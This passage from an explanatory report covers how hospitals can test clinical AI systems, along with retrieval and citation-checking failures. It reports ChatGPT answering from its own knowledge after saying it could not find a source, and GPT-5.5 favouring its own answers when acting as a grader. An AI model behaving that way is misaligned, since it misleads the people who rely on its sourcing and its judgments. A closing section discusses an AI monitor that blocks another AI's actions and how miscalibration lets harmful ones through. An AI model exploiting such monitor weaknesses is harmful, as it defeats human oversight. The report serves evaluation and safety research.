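The third design gives a general model a search tool for the field's sources, but it can go wrong, as it has in the legal products. Magesh and colleagues explain that the answer to a legal question may be spread over many cases or may not exist. Search tools usually look for similar wording, so they can return a ruling from the wrong state or one that a later court has overturned. The model may also follow what it learned in training even when the retrieved text contradicts it.

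If the search finds nothing, the model may answer anyway. In Vals AI's tests, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge. These answers earned partial marks, but a hospital that wants answers only from approved sources would need a firm rule against answering this way. Such a rule makes the model refuse more questions, including some it could have answered correctly.

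A second AI system can check the citations, although current checkers raise many false alarms. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, taking about 15 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score was 55%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct.

Several models can also review one another's answers. Wu and colleagues found that teams of general models working this way gave safer advice than single models. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. A specialist may make the same mistake as the general model it came from, and their agreement would then make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

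### How to test systems locally

A hospital can settle much of this choice by testing the candidate models on its own questions. A workable test might have 300 questions: 200 in the field, 50 outside it and 50 with no answer. The 200 field questions should reflect what the staff ask. In the *JAMA* study, 33% of the questions were about treatment and only 14% about diagnosis, whereas many published tests concentrate on diagnosis and exams.

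The unanswerable questions are most informative when each is paired with an answerable version. One version might ask for a child's dose of an antibiotic and give the child's weight, while the other leaves the weight out. The pair distinguishes a system that detects missing information, which would answer the first and ask for the weight in the second, from one that is merely cautious and declines both.

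The hospital should give every system the same questions and instructions, since abstention rates depend heavily on the prompt. It should also test each product in the form its doctors will use. Wu and colleagues got worse results in every available comparison when they typed cases into clinical products by hand than when software submitted the cases directly. The two rounds took place at slightly different times, so product updates may explain some of the difference.

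The hospital should keep the questions private. To test the effect of a leak, Wu and colleagues had two models memorise their public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. The hospital should also reword some questions without changing the right answer. Every model in that study did worse on reworded questions, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general models.

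Physicians from the relevant specialty should grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Two graders per answer are safer than one, because in Feng and colleagues' study, physicians who rated the same pair of answers came within one step of each other on a five-step scale only 74% to 77% of the time. AI graders are a poor substitute, since GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in that study. Graders should also mark what an answer leaves out, because many severe errors are omissions.

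For each question, the hospital should record the answer, any refusal and the stated confidence. For each group of questions, it can then calculate the ECE, the AUROC, the share of answerable questions refused and a score based on its own penalty for errors.

Even if a system gives no wrong answers to the 50 outside questions, its true error rate there could be as high as about 6%, because the sample is small. Giving two systems the same questions makes them easier to compare, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose that of the 200 questions in the field, system A alone is right on 30 and system B alone on 14. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

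The final part of the test should include doctors. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians managed cases with and without AI. Those with AI did better, but they often left out good advice it had given them. Kucharski describes a study of Kenyan clinics in which clinicians ignored just over 60% of an assistant's suggested edits and were more likely to adopt its harmful recommendations than its beneficial ones. Calibrated confidence protects patients only if doctors check answers marked 60% more carefully than those marked 95%.

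The hospital should repeat the test after every update. OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026, less than three months after both studies of its earlier system, and the general models in those studies also have successors. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by date, because it had no version number. Since a product can change without notice, the hospital should also rerun a smaller set of questions on a fixed schedule.

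### The safety argument for narrow systems

Some researchers favour limited AI systems for reasons beyond their use in hospitals. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argues that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent with broad goals. The calibration evidence bears only on whether each service would stay within its task. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning results show that narrow training doesn't ensure this, so the limits would have to come from scope checks and restricted permissions outside the model.

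Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It would need broad knowledge, so its safety would not come from narrow training. They suggest using it to block another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

That use depends on calibration. If the limit is 1% and the system assigns a probability of 0.5% to actions that cause harm 5% of the time, it will allow all of them. Even after Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence, the calibration error outside the training field was far too large for a 1% limit. But they mainly used a small model, and Bengio and colleagues propose a different training method, so the result doesn't refute their proposal. A test of the proposal would have to measure calibration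 on rare harms, because the average error can be low even when the system underestimates a small risk tenfold.
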